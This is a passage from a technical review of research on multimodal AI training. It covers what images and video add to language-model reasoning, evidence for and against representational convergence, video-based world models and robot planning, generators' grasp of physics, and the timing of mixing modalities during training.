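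Other scores moved by similar amounts. In the 3-billion-parameter models, the same multimodal data coincided with a gain of 5.6 points on one programming test and a loss of 4.1 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The improvement in spatial reasoning is probably real, since it appeared at five of the six model sizes, but its magnitude is uncertain. The multimodal data also included extra text, in captions and articles, which could account for some of the benefit.

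The gain from examples in the prompt grew more regularly with model size, from nothing in the smallest model to 2.43 points in the largest. About 60% of the largest model's gain came from the five spatial tests, where scores rose by an average of 6.1 points. On OmniSpatial, one of the five, the score rose from 22.8 to 37.0.

With examples in the prompt, however, the same model got worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Its score on CountBench, a counting test, fell from 34.1 to 23.7. Wu and colleagues had cut the maximum number of tokens per image from 1,536 to 512 to make room for the examples. The less detailed pictures may explain the fall, so 2.43 points could understate the value of the examples.

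Adding multimodal data improved scores on some visual tests much more than on others. As the amount rose from 25 billion to 75 billion tokens, the largest model's score for reading text in pictures nearly tripled, from 13.9 to 39.7, and its CountBench score doubled, from 16.7 to 34.1. Its score rose only from 56.7 to 57.2 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, and from 41.0 to 43.0 on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. This fits the idea that images mainly supply perception, while text had already supplied much of the reasoning. Chart reading is an exception, as its score stayed below 9.

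### How images could improve text-only reasoning

Training on images may improve a model's performance on tasks that contain only text. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) tested released models by giving them a long list of facts in text and asking for one of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, answered 76.0% correctly, compared with 62.6% for its text-only base model. Because released models differ in more than their image training, the researchers tried to reproduce the effect with a small network of their own.

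Researchers described several coloured shapes to a network, gave each shape a label and asked which label belonged to the red one. After training on text lists of up to eight shapes, the network answered perfectly within that range but averaged only 37.2% on longer lists. The researchers then continued its training with pictures in place of the descriptions, and later mixed text back in. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had never trained on more than eight shapes.

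After learning from text, the network found the answer by position, looking up, say, the third item in the list. This shortcut fails on longer lists. With pictures, position in the sequence was no longer reliable, and the network began matching items by their content. It kept doing so when it returned to text.

Inserting meaningless tokens between the items of text, instead of using pictures, also weakened the shortcut. It raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, a gain nearly two thirds as large as the one from pictures. Using both together raised accuracy to 83.6%. Some of what images contribute to text tasks may therefore come from variety in the training data, which other kinds of data could also supply.

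Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for the effect inside larger models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. While the model worked on text-only problems, they removed this direction from its internal state h:

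h → h − (h · v)v

In Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, this intervention lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following directions and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The model was evidently using something connected with images to solve a spatial problem stated in words.

Image training had not always created that structure. In the text-only models underlying Qwen's vision models, removing the direction already hurt tasks that invite a mental picture by about 18 to 34 points more than it hurt logic tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training largely introduced the structure in Chameleon but strengthened an existing one in Qwen. Their evidence for Chameleon is weaker, because it comes from removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design. This had little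 effect, but a direction from one network need not mean anything in another. The affected tasks also varied between models. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the removal hurt performance on a task about coloured objects but left performance on following directions almost unchanged.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more general explanation comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like those shadows, and a sufficiently capable model could work back from either to the objects that cast them.

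"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. A model that must perform many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its data than one that performs only a few tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

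They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together. For certain training methods, the similarity that it learns between observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] + constant

where p(a, b) is the probability of finding them together and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding two sentences, all the probabilities match, and a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities.

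Real data violates the assumption, because many sentences can describe one image and many images can fit one sentence. Some information also exists in only one form. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, giving "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a thought that is hard to photograph.

To measure convergence between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of the ten that match, averaged over all the images, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little.

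If the hypothesis is right, images and text are partly interchangeable as training data, and the best language model would be one trained on images as well. The hypothesis would also explain why developers can connect a finished language model to an image encoder with so little extra training.

### The case against convergence

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test was too easy. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a much larger collection, a vision model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. As the team enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed much closer to each other as the collection grew.

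Part of this fall comes from how agreement is measured. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the test becomes much stricter as the dataset grows. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at every size, agreement stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore group things into similar broad categories, such as vehicles and birds, but arrange the details within those categories differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

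The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones agreed less closely with vision models than the trend had predicted, though they were much better at reasoning tests.

Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, defend part of the trend. They suspected that Wikipedia's short, noisy captions were hiding it. When they used detailed captions written by people, agreement between a language model and a vision model rose with the language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.66 across 21 models). Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The study does not resolve the objection about detail, because it again used samples of 1,024 pairs.

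In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that larger models will not close the gap, because the gap comes from the data. Two street scenes can look almost identical while their captions have little in common. If the similarities between images differ from those between their captions in this way, no mapping that preserves similarities can turn one model's representation into the other's. This rules out complete convergence on ordinary images and captions, but not partial convergence, which Gideoni and colleagues think is likely.

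They also tested the practical consequence by joining a vision network to a language model in a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They first removed certain everyday objects, such as pizzas and umbrellas, from the paired data (images with matching text). Each network had already learned these objects separately, so the combined model should have recognised them anyway if the two networks' representations had matched well enough. It named them in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the paired data included them.

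Coarse agreement may be enough for a model to apply some reasoning learned from text to images, while perception depends on details that the model has to learn from paired examples. No one has tested this link directly, but it would explain why text prepares a model better for some visual tasks than for others.

### What this means for forecasting

A forecast based only on the number of images would leave out the text the model learned from. When Han and colleagues kept the vision training fixed and changed only the text, the average visual score varied by 2 points across their 30 blends and by 1.3 points between their two large models. Tripling the multimodal data raised the average visual score of Wu and colleagues' largest model by 4.4 points, from 33.1 to 37.5. The tests and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of text can matter almost half as much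 as a large increase in images.

Part of the gain from images is therefore determined by the model's earlier training on text. Two developers could add identical images to models of the same size and see different improvements because one model had learned from more technical text. The same images might also give one model a new way to handle spatial problems but only strengthen what another already had, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for Chameleon and Qwen. A developer can estimate some of this in advance by attaching an image encoder to the text-only model and giving it brief vision training.

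A model can fail on a familiar object simply because its paired data didn't include it, as happened with pizzas and umbrellas. For perception, a list of what the images and captions cover may predict such failures better than the total number of tokens does.

These methods work best when text training finishes before image training begins, as it did for Han and colleagues. When a model learns from both together, there is no text-only model to test, so a forecaster would have to train one separately for comparison.

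## What video adds: motion, physics and the prediction of actions

A few frames of video show whether a ball above a table is rising, falling or hanging from a thread, which a still image doesn't. Video also records the order of events, and often the action that caused a change. Many researchers hope that training on video will produce a world model, meaning one that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action.

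Some questions about a video can be answered from a single frame. A pool in the background, for example, is usually enough to identify swimming. To measure what motion adds, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's video encoder of the same name with encoders trained on still images. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hand movements in which one frame rarely gives the answer, V-JEPA 2 identified 75.3% of the actions. Three still-image encoders, which processed the frames separately, scored between 49.9% and 55.4%. The still-image encoders did slightly better at naming the object in a photograph, with 86.1% to 88.0% against 84.6%.

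The 20-point gap probably overstates the value of video, because V-JEPA 2's pretraining data included clips from Something-Something v2. On two other motion tests, which use dives and hand gestures, V-JEPA 2 led the best still-image encoder by 7.6 and 4.3 points. The encoders also differed in ways other than whether they had trained on video. Still, V-JEPA 2 was ahead on all three motion tests and behind on photographs, as one would expect if video mainly helps a model recognize motion.

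### Generating frames or predicting representations

Most video models learn to generate frames by removing noise from encoded pictures, as the model of Tong and colleagues did, but they usually process a whole clip at once, guided by its opening frames or a text description. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, and a decoder turns the result into pictures. OpenAI's Sora works this way. Because the model must produce complete pictures, it has to fill in every leaf on a tree, even though nobody could predict how each leaf will move.

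V-JEPA 2 avoids this by predicting a summary of the missing frames instead of the frames themselves. During training, a program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors that belong to the hidden ones. The loss is

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

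where x is the visible part of the clip, m the positions of the hidden blocks, y the complete clip, E the encoder and P the predictor. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's slowly, and training doesn't adjust it directly. Without this precaution, the encoder could produce the same vector for every clip, which would bring the loss to zero without the model having learned anything.

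*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The approach complicates forecasting because the encoder produces its own targets, so a lower loss may only mean that the targets have become easier to predict. Scaling laws for text avoid this problem because the next word is the same for every model.

Assran and colleagues instead tracked average accuracy on six classification tests, starting with a 300-million-parameter model trained on 2 million videos. Increasing the number of videos to 22 million raised accuracy by 1.0 point. Enlarging the model to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, training it for longer added 0.8, and using sharper and longer clips added 0.7, bringing the average to 88.2%. The extra videos mostly improved the recognition of objects and scenes rather than motion.

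V-JEPA 2 was also tested on predicting what a person would do next. It was given video of cooks in their own kitchens that stopped one second before an action began, and it made five guesses from 3,568 possible actions, such as "wash sink". The right action was among the five 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

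### From watching to acting

To plan, a robot must predict the effect of moving its arm in a particular way, and ordinary video rarely includes a record of the actions that caused what it shows. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training. They froze the encoder, which had learned from over a million hours of internet video, and trained a new network with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video that included the arm's position in each frame. The new network learned to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement.

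The robot then tries to reach a result shown in a photograph. The system samples several hundred possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to the photograph's. After refining the choice several times, it makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The team tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they used Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, and Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained both further on the same collection of robot recordings, but tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

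| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

With ten trials, a difference of one or two successes means little, but the differences in placing objects are too large to be luck. Cosmos's failures may come partly from a smaller search, since it considered only a tenth as many options at each step as V-JEPA 2. Even so, it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. At that speed a single pick-and-place attempt would take over an hour, which is a practical disadvantage of planning by generating video.

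The team also gave V-JEPA 2 photographs of the intermediate stages of the placing tasks, which may be why it placed objects more reliably than it grasped them. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Because the table compares complete systems, it can't show how much of the success came from the million hours of ordinary video.

### Adding video to a training mixture

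Tong and colleagues measured the contribution of video more directly by changing the training data and keeping the model the same. They trained a baseline version on 520 billion tokens of web text alone, and other versions on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data.

The mixture with raw, uncaptioned video predicted text best, slightly beating the baseline on held-out web text. The mixture with captioned web images did worst and fell behind the baseline. A mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of moving robots also fell behind, but only very slightly. Relative to the baseline, all the mixtures did worse on a private collection of notes than on the web text. The notes differed more from the training text, so the mixtures may make text prediction slightly worse in a way that the web text doesn't reveal.

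Because video did not worsen prediction of web text, Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions rather than the images. Captions are an unusual kind of writing, and a model trained on many of them learns to predict that style. The team measured how far three sets of captions were from ordinary web text by comparing their average vectors in a separate language model. The distance was 0.196 for the original web captions, 0.215 for captions of stock photographs and 0.286 for captions that another model had rewritten. The stock and rewritten captions also harmed text prediction more than the original ones did. Three sets are too few to establish a pattern, but together with the video result they make the explanation plausible. The rewritten captions did, however, improve answers to questions about images.

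Several features of the design made interference less likely. The video was added without reducing the amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when video replaces text in a fixed budget. The network had separate layers for text and visual tokens, which the team had already found to reduce conflict between them. Every frame passed through SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on pictures with text, so even the model with no captions in its own training data benefited from captions indirectly.

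In another experiment, the team tested whether a model that must answer questions about images should train only on such questions. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of these questions. Three others trained on 20 billion, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All three had a higher average score across 16 tests than the model trained only on questions.

Plain text also worked, so this result isn't mainly about video. Varied training data seems to have helped more than five times as much training on questions. Every model also had a final round of training on about 7 million visual questions and instructions before the tests, which probably reduced the disadvantage of having seen fewer questions earlier.

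### Navigation with little navigation data

Video had a clearer advantage in navigation. Tong and colleagues gave the model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, with numbers for the distance and the turn, and had it generate the view after the movement. They compared training on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings, on 100 billion, and on 50 billion plus 50 billion tokens of general data. Doubling the navigation data helped moderately. Adding text, captioned images or video helped more, and raw video helped most.

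They then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance hardly improved above a 1% share. They conclude that the model learned to predict movement mostly from general training, and needed the navigation data only to adapt that ability to the task.

One per cent of the data was still 2 billion tokens, enough for nearly 8 million frames at 256 tokens each, including any repeats. The rest of the mixture included video clips with written descriptions of the actions that led from one part to the next, and the share of these clips rose as the share of navigation data fell. The result is strong evidence that a model needs little data from the particular robots, but weaker evidence that it can learn the effects of actions from video alone.

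For each of 120 possible routes over the next two seconds, the model predicted what the camera would see. Its plan was the average of the five routes whose final predicted view best matched a goal picture. The team then measured how far this plan was from the route a robot had taken in a recording, so no robot moved during the test. A robot could still hit a chair while following a plan that scores well on this measure. The model could also respond to commands such as "get out of the shadow!", but the evidence is a set of examples without a success rate.

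The model received raw video as separately encoded frames, only one per second, whereas V-JEPA 2 trained on about four frames per second and encoded them in pairs. A ball dropped from one metre lands in less than half a second, so at one frame per second its whole fall could happen between two frames. Video therefore probably helped with navigation by teaching the model how a place looks from successive positions, rather than by teaching it about fast motion. These results don't show what the same hours of video would add at 24 frames per second.

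### Tasks that a video generator had not practised

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim for video, proposing that video generators are becoming general tools for vision, as language models did for text. The team at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a starting picture and a written instruction, then judged whether the eight-second video it produced carried out the task. They tried 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each. Apart from removing noise, Veo 3 had not been explicitly trained for any of them. The table gives a selection.

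| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred picture | 12 |
| Outline the edges in a picture | 11 |
| Show a rock sinking in water | 10 |
| Show a bottle cap floating | 7 |
| Show objects falling on Earth, with air resistance | 6 |
| Set an object alight with a burner | 3 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
| Colour a black-and-white picture | 1 |

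The team use a generous standard, taking any success as a sign that the model has the ability and a high success rate as a sign that the ability is reliable. In 11 of 12 videos, a person used a tool to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium, but something passed through the glass in 10 of those 11.

For seven tasks, the team ran larger tests, most of which allowed ten attempts per problem and counted the best one. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. Allowing ten attempts raises the score considerably, since a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each attempt would also reach about 78%. In a counting task, Veo 3 got the right number of animals within ten attempts in up to 93% of cases, but ten random guesses between one and nine would have included the right number in 69%.

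Specialised programs were still better at some of the tasks, such as detecting edges, where the best scored 0.90 and Veo 3 scored 0.77. Veo 3 could complete visual analogies involving changes in colour or size. It did worse than chance on those involving reflection or rotation, so it was making the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

Some of the reasoning may not come from video. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 through a service in which a language model first rewrites each instruction, and they think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. But when it received the mazes as typed characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and worse on the largest.

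Results also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best instruction scored 40 points higher than the worst on recognisable shapes and 64 points higher on random patterns. The team argue that their results are therefore a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. A forecast that a model "can solve mazes" is too vague unless it specifies the wording of the instruction and the number of attempts.

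### Physical laws or similar clips

When Veo 3 shows a rock sinking, it may have learned something general about density, or it may be imitating the many clips in which rocks sink. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that the prompt can also supply the outcome, so an apple may fall in a generated video simply because the text described it falling.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. Optimists say that a model can't predict the next frame well without learning how objects move, just as a language model can't predict text well without learning something about its meaning. Sceptics reply that a model can't intervene if it learns only from video. A child can push a toy to find out what makes it move, while the model has to separate cause from coincidence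 using only what people have filmed.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated world simple enough for exact measurement. They trained video generators from scratch on clips of coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. The generators then continued videos from the first three frames, and the team measured the error in each ball's velocity.

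Within the range of sizes and speeds in the training data, the predictions were almost perfect. For balls rolling at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the measuring method itself. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither a hundred times more data nor a model 14 times larger reliably reduced it.

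The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the opening frames, because it moved much like a fast ball going the other way. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a red square into a ball. When the examples conflicted, the models gave priority to colour, then size, speed and shape.

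The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene used four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible sets. When the team increased the number of sets in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos generated for the remaining sets fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the improvement could be due to either variety or quantity. This kind of generalisation may matter more in practice than the other, since most everyday scenes are new arrangements of familiar things.

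These were small models trained only on simple shapes. A generator trained on varied real footage might be more likely to learn a general rule. Two tests of commercial and open generators give some idea of whether this has happened.

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real events twice each from three angles, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator received either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those seconds, and had to produce the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matched the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurred. A score of 100% means that the generated video was as close to the real one as a second recording of the same event. The best of the generators, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 29.5%. One weakness of the method is that a physically possible video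 loses points if it differs from the recording.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided that problem by comparing two objects in the same video. Two blocks of different mass, for example, should slide down identical ramps in the same time, whatever that time is. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

which is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. For throws and collisions, the score is instead the share of videos in which the right object travels further. The team tested six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, on eight kinds of motion. None scored above 0.42 overall. On a single pair of blocks, that score would mean that one took almost four times as long as the other. The average also excludes videos in which the motion was obviously wrong, such as a dropped object that didn't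 fall.

All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so we can infer little about the physics from how convincing a video looks. Larger versions of the same generators did no better than smaller ones. The team had used an image editor to remove the strings and release mechanisms from the starting pictures, which may have made some scenes harder to interpret, but this is unlikely to explain errors of this size in all six generators.

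*Apple-π* (2026) is somewhat more favourable. Its tests suggest that current generators can reproduce motion that follows a single law, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum. They do worse when one event leads to another, because they get position, speed or direction wrong at the transition. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that video generators imitate similar clips from their training rather than having learned physical laws, though the imitation is flexible enough to cover many new arrangements. Forecasters can therefore probably predict how well a generator will handle physics better from whether its training footage covers the relevant objects, speeds and combinations than from the generator's size or picture quality.

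### Why video has yielded less reasoning than text

Models trained mainly on text can write programs and solve difficult mathematics problems. No model trained mainly on video has comparable general reasoning, although video contains far more detail about the world. This difference has two well-known explanations.

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* that text is a record of human thought. People have already observed the world, decided what matters and worked out the consequences, and a model that learns to predict their writing copies some of that process. A model that predicts video has to find the useful concepts for itself. On this view, language models have taken a shortcut to human abilities without acquiring the human capacity to learn from experience.

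Yann LeCun, a former senior researcher at Meta who co-authored both *V-JEPA 2* and the paper by Tong and colleagues, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He worked on the Tong paper before he left the company, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*. In his view, text leaves out most of the world's physics, geometry and causes. *A Survey* (2025) reports his view that humans build their internal models of the world through visual experience. The problem, on this account, is how models learn from video. Much of a video generator's training goes into details that nobody could predict, so its poor reasoning is weak evidence of what models could learn from video.

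The two agree that text contains human reasoning but leaves out much of the physical world. They disagree about whether the main obstacle is the content of video or the way models learn from it.

Levine's explanation fits Han and colleagues' finding that technical text improves later performance on visual tasks. LeCun can cite the robot experiments, in which V-JEPA 2 did much better than a generator trained on about 20 times as many hours of video. But those tasks involved moving cups and boxes over a few seconds, which is very different from general reasoning.

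Neither result distinguishes between the explanations. Tong and colleagues trained their models on text and video together. Almost a third of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from a collection of instructional videos, and even without sound, a video of someone repairing a bicycle shows that person following a plan.

A better experiment would vary the content of the video and the method of learning independently. One set of models would learn from silent footage with almost no trace of human thought, such as weather, rivers and falling rocks. Another would learn from silent footage of people solving puzzles, building things and working through problems on a board. Within each set, half the models would learn by generating frames and half by predicting representations. All the models would be the same size and get the same amount of training, and none could use an encoder that had learned from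 captions. The two kinds of footage would also need to match in the variety of their objects and movement, because footage of people at work may be more varied than footage of rivers.

Each model would then get the same brief training on unfamiliar problems that need no language. Some could be abstract, such as finding the rule behind a series of patterns. Others could be physical, such as planning how to get a sofa through a narrow door, a task Veo 3 failed. If Levine is right, the footage of people should produce much better reasoning under both methods. Predicting representations should bring a large improvement even with the footage of rocks and rivers if LeCun is right.

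A failure in small models would not be conclusive, especially as Tong and colleagues found that vision needs more additional data than language as models grow. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and compare the trends. If Levine is right, forecasters should measure how much human problem-solving the videos show rather than how many hours they last. If LeCun is right, forecasters who rely on the record of today's generators could expect too little from the same footage once the method of learning improves.

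## Adding a modality later or mixing from the start

Han and colleagues finished training their models on text before introducing any images, while Wu and colleagues mixed text and images from the first step. Neither experiment can show whether the order matters, because that requires training models on the same text and images and varying only the point at which the images are introduced. In the few experiments that have done this, the differences were moderate and mostly favoured mixing early.

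### Three ways to combine text and images

In late fusion, the connector between the pretrained image encoder and language model converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model expects. A first round of training on captioned images often adjusts only the connector. A second round, on questions and answers about pictures, usually adjusts the language model as well. If the language model stays frozen throughout, its handling of text can't get worse, but it also can't learn new ways of processing the connector's output.

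In continual pretraining, the developer resumes training a finished language model to predict the next token, using billions of tokens of new data and leaving most of the weights trainable. The new data may be only captioned images or may include some of the original text.

Native multimodal training starts from scratch, so there are no earlier skills to protect, but the network has to learn language and vision at the same time.

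Developers often use "native" loosely, as with Gemma 4. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a "native multimodal model", but the Chinese company Moonshot AI built it by taking a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and visual data. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) also call their model native because they train its language and vision parts together, although the language part comes from a finished model. Strictly speaking, both are examples of continual pretraining.

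### How new data overwrites old skills

For each batch of data, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The size of the step depends on the learning rate, η. If g_old and g_new are the gradients on the old and the new data, one step on the new data changes the old loss by roughly

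change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

When both kinds of data require similar changes, the product is positive and the old loss falls, which is called transfer. If the changes are opposite, the old loss rises, which is called interference. When the model trains only on new data, nothing counteracts this damage, and it can build up over thousands of steps. The usual remedy is to keep some old data in the mixture so that the old loss also contributes to every step.

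Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining. To teach the finished model much that is new, they have to raise the rate again (re-warming), and the resulting larger updates can disrupt what the model has already learned.

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on text alone and then on captioned images alone. Its final text loss was 5.85, compared with 3.03 for a model trained on the same data mixed throughout. It therefore gave the correct next token an average probability of about 0.3%, compared with 4.9% for the mixed model.

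Some forgetting can occur even when most of the new data is text. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (VLMs are vision-language models), Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on 28 billion tokens, 90% text and 10% captioned images, then fine-tuned it on visual questions and instructions. Its average score on text tests, measured in points above chance, fell from 25.7 to 21.3 after the continued training and to 15.4 after the fine-tuning. Most of the first drop came from one test of biomedical questions, PubMedQA, where accuracy fell from 66.2% to 38.6%.

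### Code in pretraining or in instruction tuning

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of these experiments on timing in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They tested whether code helps more in pretraining or in instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. For this they built CodePanGu, the model that Petty and colleagues later criticised for its larger amount of training data. The table gives accuracy for models with 2.6 billion parameters. Both models in the last two columns started from the text-only model.

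| Test | Pretraining on text | Pretraining on text and code | Tuning on text | Tuning on text and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| School science | 45.9 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 28.7 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 48.2 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that code improves general reasoning more when it is included in pretraining. The evidence is weak, because the two pretrained models came from different training efforts. The text-only model, PanGu, already existed. For CodePanGu, the team collected their own 100 gigabytes of text from similar sources, used a tokenizer with a vocabulary three times as large, and added 50 gigabytes of code. Any of these differences could have changed the scores.

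The comparison between stages is also unequal, since instruction tuning included only about 150,000 code examples. The logic result is especially fragile. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/22, which suggests it had 22 questions and the gain was one extra correct answer.

On a test of writing short Python programs, scored by overlap with a reference answer, the text-only model scored 5.6 after tuning on code instructions and zero after tuning on text instructions. CodePanGu scored 24.9 after the same tuning on code. The code instructions apparently helped much more when the model had already learned from code, although differences between the two base models affect this comparison too.

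### Joining text and images early or late in the network

"Early" and "late" fusion can also refer to the design of a network instead of the timing of its data. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use the terms this way in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, for which they trained 457 models from scratch, with 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters. In their early-fusion models, pieces of an image pass through one simple layer into the main network, while in their late-fusion models the pieces first go through a separate image encoder, which also starts untrained. Both designs train on text and images from the start.

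Early fusion had a slightly lower loss in the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the two designs performed about equally at the largest sizes. Late fusion needed more parameters to make the best use of a given amount of computation. After further training on visual questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% and its late-fusion counterpart averaged 46.8%.

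Joining a ready-made encoder to a language model may still be a good choice, because the encoder benefits from earlier training that the encoders in this study did not have.

### Starting from a finished language model

Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from a 1-billion-parameter language model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up in predicting captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of multimodal data, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and illustrated documents. They suggest that training from scratch could be more efficient once the original language model's training is counted. A developer who already has that model would still save a lot of training by using it.

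Tian and colleagues found a larger penalty for starting from scratch. The model they trained from scratch needed over ten times as much data to reach a similar loss, and it still wrote worse captions. But they trained it only on captioned web images, so it had to learn English from short, noisy captions. Shukor and colleagues also trained on illustrated documents and plain text, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

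Tian and colleagues started from an existing language model and needed only about 600 million image-text pairs to make NaViL competitive with leading late-fusion models. They also found that larger language models work best with larger image encoders. Developers who attach the same encoder to language models of every size are therefore probably not getting the best results.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much more computation a model trained natively on mixed data needs to reach the same text loss as a text-only model. It needs 4.7% more with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, 9.8% more with two, and 16.9% more with three. Adding the multimodal tokens to an unchanged amount of text would take 10%, 20% or 30% more, so the multimodal data seems to replace a small part of the text. These estimates come from fitted curves, and achieving them might require a different model size.

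### Experiments that change when images enter

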